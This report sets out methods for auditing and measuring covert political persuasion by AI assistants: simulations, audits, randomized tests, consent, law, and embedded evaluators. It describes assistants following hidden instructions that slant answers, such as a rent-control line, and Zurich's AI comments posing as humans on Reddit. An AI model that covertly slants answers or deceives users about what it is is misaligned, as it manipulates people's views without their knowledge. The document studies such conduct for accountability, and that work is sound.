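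Simulations are better at showing which messages work best than at estimating how large their effects are. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), the pattern of simulated news-framing effects correlated at 0.85 with the human pattern. But the average simulated effect was 0.64 SD, compared with 0.10 SD for people, and improved personas lowered the simulated average only to 0.39–0.48 SD. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, also found that models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not reliably reproduce their size.

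Dividing by a standard correction factor would not solve this, because the amount of exaggeration varies. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, gave the same environmental messages to people and to simulated participants. The messages moved the simulated participants significantly but hardly moved the people. The choice of simulator can even change the direction of the effect. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an unskilled persuader moved one kind of simulated target toward its side and another kind slightly away. Investigators can reasonably use simulated people to choose which of 20 slanted wordings to test, but they need real people to measure how large an effect the chosen wording has.

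### A staged procedure

Audits come first because they are cheap enough to run often. Auditors put a fixed set of questions to the assistant every month and after every known update, and retest any apparent change with new prompts. At this stage they are looking for a change in the answers, and should not treat its frequency among synthetic users as the rate at which real users encounter it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found more manipulative cues in conversations with synthetic participants than in those with real ones, probably because the two groups behave differently.

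If the change appears again on retesting, the investigators replay real opening messages through the old and new versions. An operator can take the messages from its logs, and outsiders can ask users to donate them. Sampling users first and then conversations is best, because otherwise the heaviest users would dominate. The replay shows how often the slant would appear in ordinary use. Multiplying that exposure by the range of effects from earlier experiments gives a provisional estimate of the average shift. If even the top of the range is negligible, the investigators can stop and repeat the calculation when exposure is likely to rise, for example before an election.

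A randomized test comes last and makes sense only if its result could change a decision. An operator that discovers a hidden instruction about rent control can delete it without measuring its effect. A test is more useful for an update that improves the assistant in most respects but also biases its answers about rents, because withdrawing the update would undo the improvements too.

In the worked example, detecting the average shift among all users would take about 2.8 million people per arm. If the operator can identify, in both arms, the users who would have seen the slanted answer, it needs only about 2,450 such users per arm. At an assumed $5 per completed survey, that costs about $25,000. But the interval would run from roughly 0.02 to 0.14 SD, about as wide as the range the investigators started with. Measuring the effect to within a quarter of its size would take 20,000 people per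 arm and cost $200,000. An operator that would withdraw the update on any clear sign of persuasion needs only the smaller test.

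## Consent, law and access

A randomized test of the rent-control line would deliberately expose people to a slant to measure how much it changes their views. Telling them about the slant first would let them decline to take part, but it could also change the result.

### How much a warning changes the effect

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labeling a chatbot as AI made no meaningful difference to how much it persuaded people. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would argue and the order to hide its goal. The chatbot moved this group's opinions by 6.3 points out of 100, compared with 12.6 points for people who saw neither. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because it told people nothing new, since 98 to 99% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without it.

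DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT argue against one of each participant's economic beliefs. Some participants first read that its training data leaned toward sources favored by the other political party. The strongest version of this message added a photo of Sam Altman with a politician from that party. It reduced the average change of opinion by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

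Orchinik and Rand (2026) used the wording closest to a consent form in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told people that someone can prompt a language model to persuade, and that the model may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced persuasion by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the model would argue made no significant further difference.

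| Message before the conversation | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|
| This is an AI | None detected |
| ChatGPT is biased against your party | 28% (95% interval: 16 to 40) |
| Language models may try to persuade you | 46% (33 to 58) |
| These are the chatbot's instructions | About half |

The percentages are less certain than the finding that warnings work. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the model argued against most participants' initial views, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, even without any attempt to persuade them. Suppose opinions move 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one, but 2 points of each shift would have happened anyway. The warning then reduces persuasion from 6 points to 2, a cut of two thirds rather than the half calculated from the raw shifts.

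If everyone in a persuasion test reads the same warning, the comparison between variants is still fair, but it measures the effect on people who have been warned and needs a larger sample. If a warning weakened covert persuasion by 48%, an effect of 0.034 SD would shrink to about 0.018 SD, and the required sample would rise from 13,600 people per arm to about 50,000. The warning may also change the conversations themselves. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who read the strongest message wrote and argued more.

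In all these experiments, people read the message just before a conversation about the topic. A consent form that someone read two months ago might have much less effect on a passing remark about rents.

### What to tell participants, and when

One compromise is general consent, in which users agree to take part in research that compares versions of the assistant, knowing that the investigators will not explain the differences until later. Participants in the eight-week field test, for example, had agreed to a study that might show them persuasive information. US rules for federally funded research exempt some brief, harmless experiments from full review if participants agree in advance to be misled about the purpose. A test lasting months would be too long for this exemption and would need a fuller ethics review.

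The more a consent form reveals about persuasion, the more it resembles Orchinik and Rand's warning. A vaguer form interferes less with the result but gives people less information for deciding whether to take part. A sentence in the assistant's terms of service is even weaker consent, since few users will read it and users can refuse only by giving up the product. General consent also limits whom the result applies to, because people who volunteer may trust the assistant more than people who don't.

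Delayed debriefing means telling participants about the slant after the final survey, showing them the evidence it left out and letting them withdraw their data. This protects the measurement, but participants may hold the altered opinion for weeks before anyone corrects it. In Velez and colleagues' social media pilot, about three fifths of the effect remained three weeks after the first measurement. Debriefing can also bias the results if more people withdraw from the slanted arm, perhaps because they are angry at having been misled. Investigators can reduce this risk by giving both arms the same explanation, and they should report how many people withdrew from each.

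Investigators can also test only changes that the operator already plans to release. In the worked example, an update that slants answers about rents changed about 120,000 opinions on an evenly split yes-no question when released to all 100 million users. A test with 2,450 exposed users in the slanted arm would change only about 100 opinions. If the operator would otherwise have released the update to everyone at once, the test spares most users and may prevent the release.

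This argument doesn't cover an arm that investigators slant on purpose, such as one of two arms given mirror-image instructions, because its users would not otherwise have encountered the slant. It also doesn't excuse an operator that plans to deceive its users and randomizes the deception. For an ordinary update, a public notice, an easy way to opt out and a commitment to publish the result seem sufficient. A deliberately slanted arm should use volunteers who have agreed to possible deception and end with a debriefing.

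### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether emotions spread through a social network. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones, and hiding positive posts had the opposite effect. The largest difference was about 0.02 standard deviations.

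The users did not know they were in an experiment. *Emotional Contagion*, in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, recounts the criticism that followed when the paper appeared in June 2014. Critics objected that participants had consented only by accepting Facebook's terms of service, and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Cornell University, where two of the three authors had worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

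According to the German research institute HIIG, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni defended the study by arguing that talk of manipulation was overblown because the effect was so small, and that online platforms constantly nudge users in similar ways without their knowledge. The first argument is weak because even a tiny effect matters at Facebook's scale, as the researchers themselves argued. The second is stronger, since Facebook would have needed no one's permission to make the same change permanently for everyone, but it is as much a criticism of ordinary platform practice as a defense of the experiment.

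PNAS published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about Facebook's 2014 emotional contagion study, citing questions about informed consent and the opportunity to opt out, but did not retract the paper. Facebook introduced an internal review process for research later that year. Companies may also have concluded from the response that they risked more by publishing an experiment than by running one.

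### Zurich's covert comments on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts posed as human. One claimed to be a rape survivor, another a trauma counselor and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

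The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The moderators objected that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, that its members had come to talk to people, and that nobody had asked them for consent. The researchers replied that the university's ethics committee had approved the project, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic. They considered the subject important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

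Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish. Their draft reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human replies did. However, the researchers had randomized only the type of AI comment, so the comparison with human replies was not experimental.

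Zurich's experiment went wrong even though it had an ethics committee, while Facebook's had no meaningful outside review. The Zurich researchers could not argue that they were merely studying a routine change, because they introduced a deception that no one was otherwise planning, in a community that explicitly prohibited it. A hidden rent-control line would have some of the same problem, because people who ask an assistant why rents are high do not expect it to argue for a side.

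### The legal risks for outside auditors

A sock-puppet audit deceives a company instead of the public, but it often violates the company's terms of service, which may prohibit false accounts or automated collection of answers. The company can ban the accounts, which destroys any histories the auditors have built up. In August 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had been studying political ads through a browser extension that volunteers had installed.

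US auditors have also worried about being imprisoned under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access. Sandvig, who recommended using hired testers for audits partly because of this risk, joined other researchers in challenging the law in 2016. Two of them, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, were still pursuing the case when it ended. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and job postings on hiring sites to test for discrimination.

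In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in March 2020 that violating a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). A user must bypass a barrier, such as a password check, that limits who may enter. Wilson and Mislove planned to pay any required fees and log in to their own test accounts with passwords they had created, so they would not bypass such a barrier. The judge reasoned that terms of service are long, changeable and seldom read, and that criminalizing violations would let every website write its own criminal law.

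The ruling left several questions open:

- The court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects this kind of research. It dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was not a crime.
- It noted that breaking terms of service may still have consequences under civil law, so a company might sue for breach of contract.
- It did not decide whether a cease-and-desist letter withdraws a user's permission to visit a site.
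- It did not consider auditors who get past a check by using false or borrowed information about a real business.

Security Boulevard's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) adds that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia. In their audit of X, Morosini and colleagues overstated what the court held by describing it as a 2018 decision that allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms. More usefully, they had a law clinic review their approach, and they limited the effect on other people by never having their synthetic users post anything.

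The risk of prosecution has fallen further since then. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also interpreted the CFAA narrowly, although it left open whether contracts and policies can limit a user's access. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone created fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. But the department can change its policy, and neither development prevents a company from suing.

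A cease-and-desist letter would make an auditor's legal position less certain. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that it would be bizarre for such a letter to have more legal force than a binding contract, but the question remained unsettled after *Sandvig*. Asking the provider for permission first would remove most of the legal risk. It would also let the provider identify the synthetic users and give them better answers, just as informing human participants can change how they respond.

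### What European and US rules cover

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. It also requires yearly independent audits. Both rules apply only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A popular chatbot is covered only if it is part of a designated service, as Grok's public replies on X are, or if the Commission designates the chatbot or its search function. Even then, the right to request data does not let researchers assign users to different variants.

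The EU's AI Act covers chatbots more directly but gives outside researchers little access. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, the kind of disclosure that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor but do not cover chatbots. The AI Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This ban probably would not cover a mild slant on rent control. A voluntary code for developers of the most powerful models lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess and generally calls for outside evaluators, but it does not require experiments on users.

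In July, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) proposed a policy statement on slanted chatbot answers. The FTC argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs to pursue "undisclosed ideological objectives", because people reasonably expect accuracy and objectivity. The hidden rent-control line seems to fit this description. An audit comparing answers with and without the line would be useful evidence. Investigators might not need to show that the answers changed anyone's opinion, because the alleged deception is about the product.

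The proposal goes well beyond hidden instructions and could also apply to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers, Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The New Republic (2026) notes that the proposal mentions xAI only in a footnote about how companies advertise accuracy, despite Grok's record of altered prompts. It also reports that in 2025 Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to four companies whose chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

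These objections are serious because auditors disagree about what counts as a neutral answer. A regulator that punished any departure from its own idea of neutrality could push every assistant in the same direction. A rule against hidden instructions would be easier to apply fairly, since a regulator could check whether an instruction existed and whether the company had disclosed it.

The law firm BCLP notes that a policy statement is the least binding of the FTC's tools, and that a company could change what consumers reasonably expect by displaying a clear and conspicuous disclaimer. The experiments on warnings suggest that a disclaimer saying only that the user is talking to an AI would probably not reduce the persuasive effect, while one that disclosed the operator's instructions might halve it.

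### Evaluators inside the companies

Neither the EU nor the US gives outsiders a general right to experiment on an assistant's users, so outsiders need the provider's cooperation. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but are employed elsewhere, could in principle have both the provider's access to users and logs and an outsider's freedom to publish embarrassing results.

Until recently, evaluators had little control over publication. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions.

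Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team would get employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material.

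OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

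None of this work appears to include experiments on users' opinions. OpenAI's program covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, and METR's assessment at Anthropic was about how much AI speeds up AI research. The closest match is a six-week review, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect behaviors such as deception and manipulation. The review could improve OpenAI's tests of what a model does, but a persuasion test would also need a survey of users, with its own ethics review.

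Embedded evaluators would still be well placed to supervise such a survey. They could check that the software assigned users at random and that the company kept to its analysis plan. But the company's power to redact their findings would remain a problem. If it let them publish the effect on exposed users but not the share of users exposed, nobody outside the company could estimate how many opinions had changed.

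### What a published test should disclose

Readers who cannot inspect the logs need enough detail to judge whether a result could have come from a flawed design or selective reporting. A credible publication should include:

- Assignment: whether the investigators randomized messages, users or households, how many they put in each arm, exactly how the variants differed, and whether the model followed its instructions.
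- Preregistered outcomes: the survey questions, the dates of the surveys, the main analysis and the largest effect that would count as negligible, all recorded publicly before the test began.
- Exposure: the share of users in each arm who encountered the persuasive content, as well as the share of conversations that contained it, and how accurately the classifier identified it.
- Dropout: how many people in each arm stopped using the assistant, skipped the final survey or withdrew after a debriefing.
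- Null results: every planned outcome and every comparable test, including those that found nothing.

The publication should also state who could delay, edit or block it, and whether anyone did.

Orchinik and Rand show why dropout matters even in a short experiment. In their second study, 7.9% of people who got no warning dropped out, compared with 11.6% of those who were warned and told which side the model would argue. If the answers were normally distributed, Lee bounds would allow a bias of up to 0.09 SD. Orchinik and Rand got nearly the same overall result when they left out the group with the higher dropout, but a bias of that size could create or hide an effect the size of the 0.034 SD one in the eight-week test.

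They also state that they have reported every study their team has run on these warnings in politics. A company that tests updates every month could make a similar statement, but outsiders could not check it. Registering each test publicly before it starts would be more convincing, because outsiders could then see if a result was missing.
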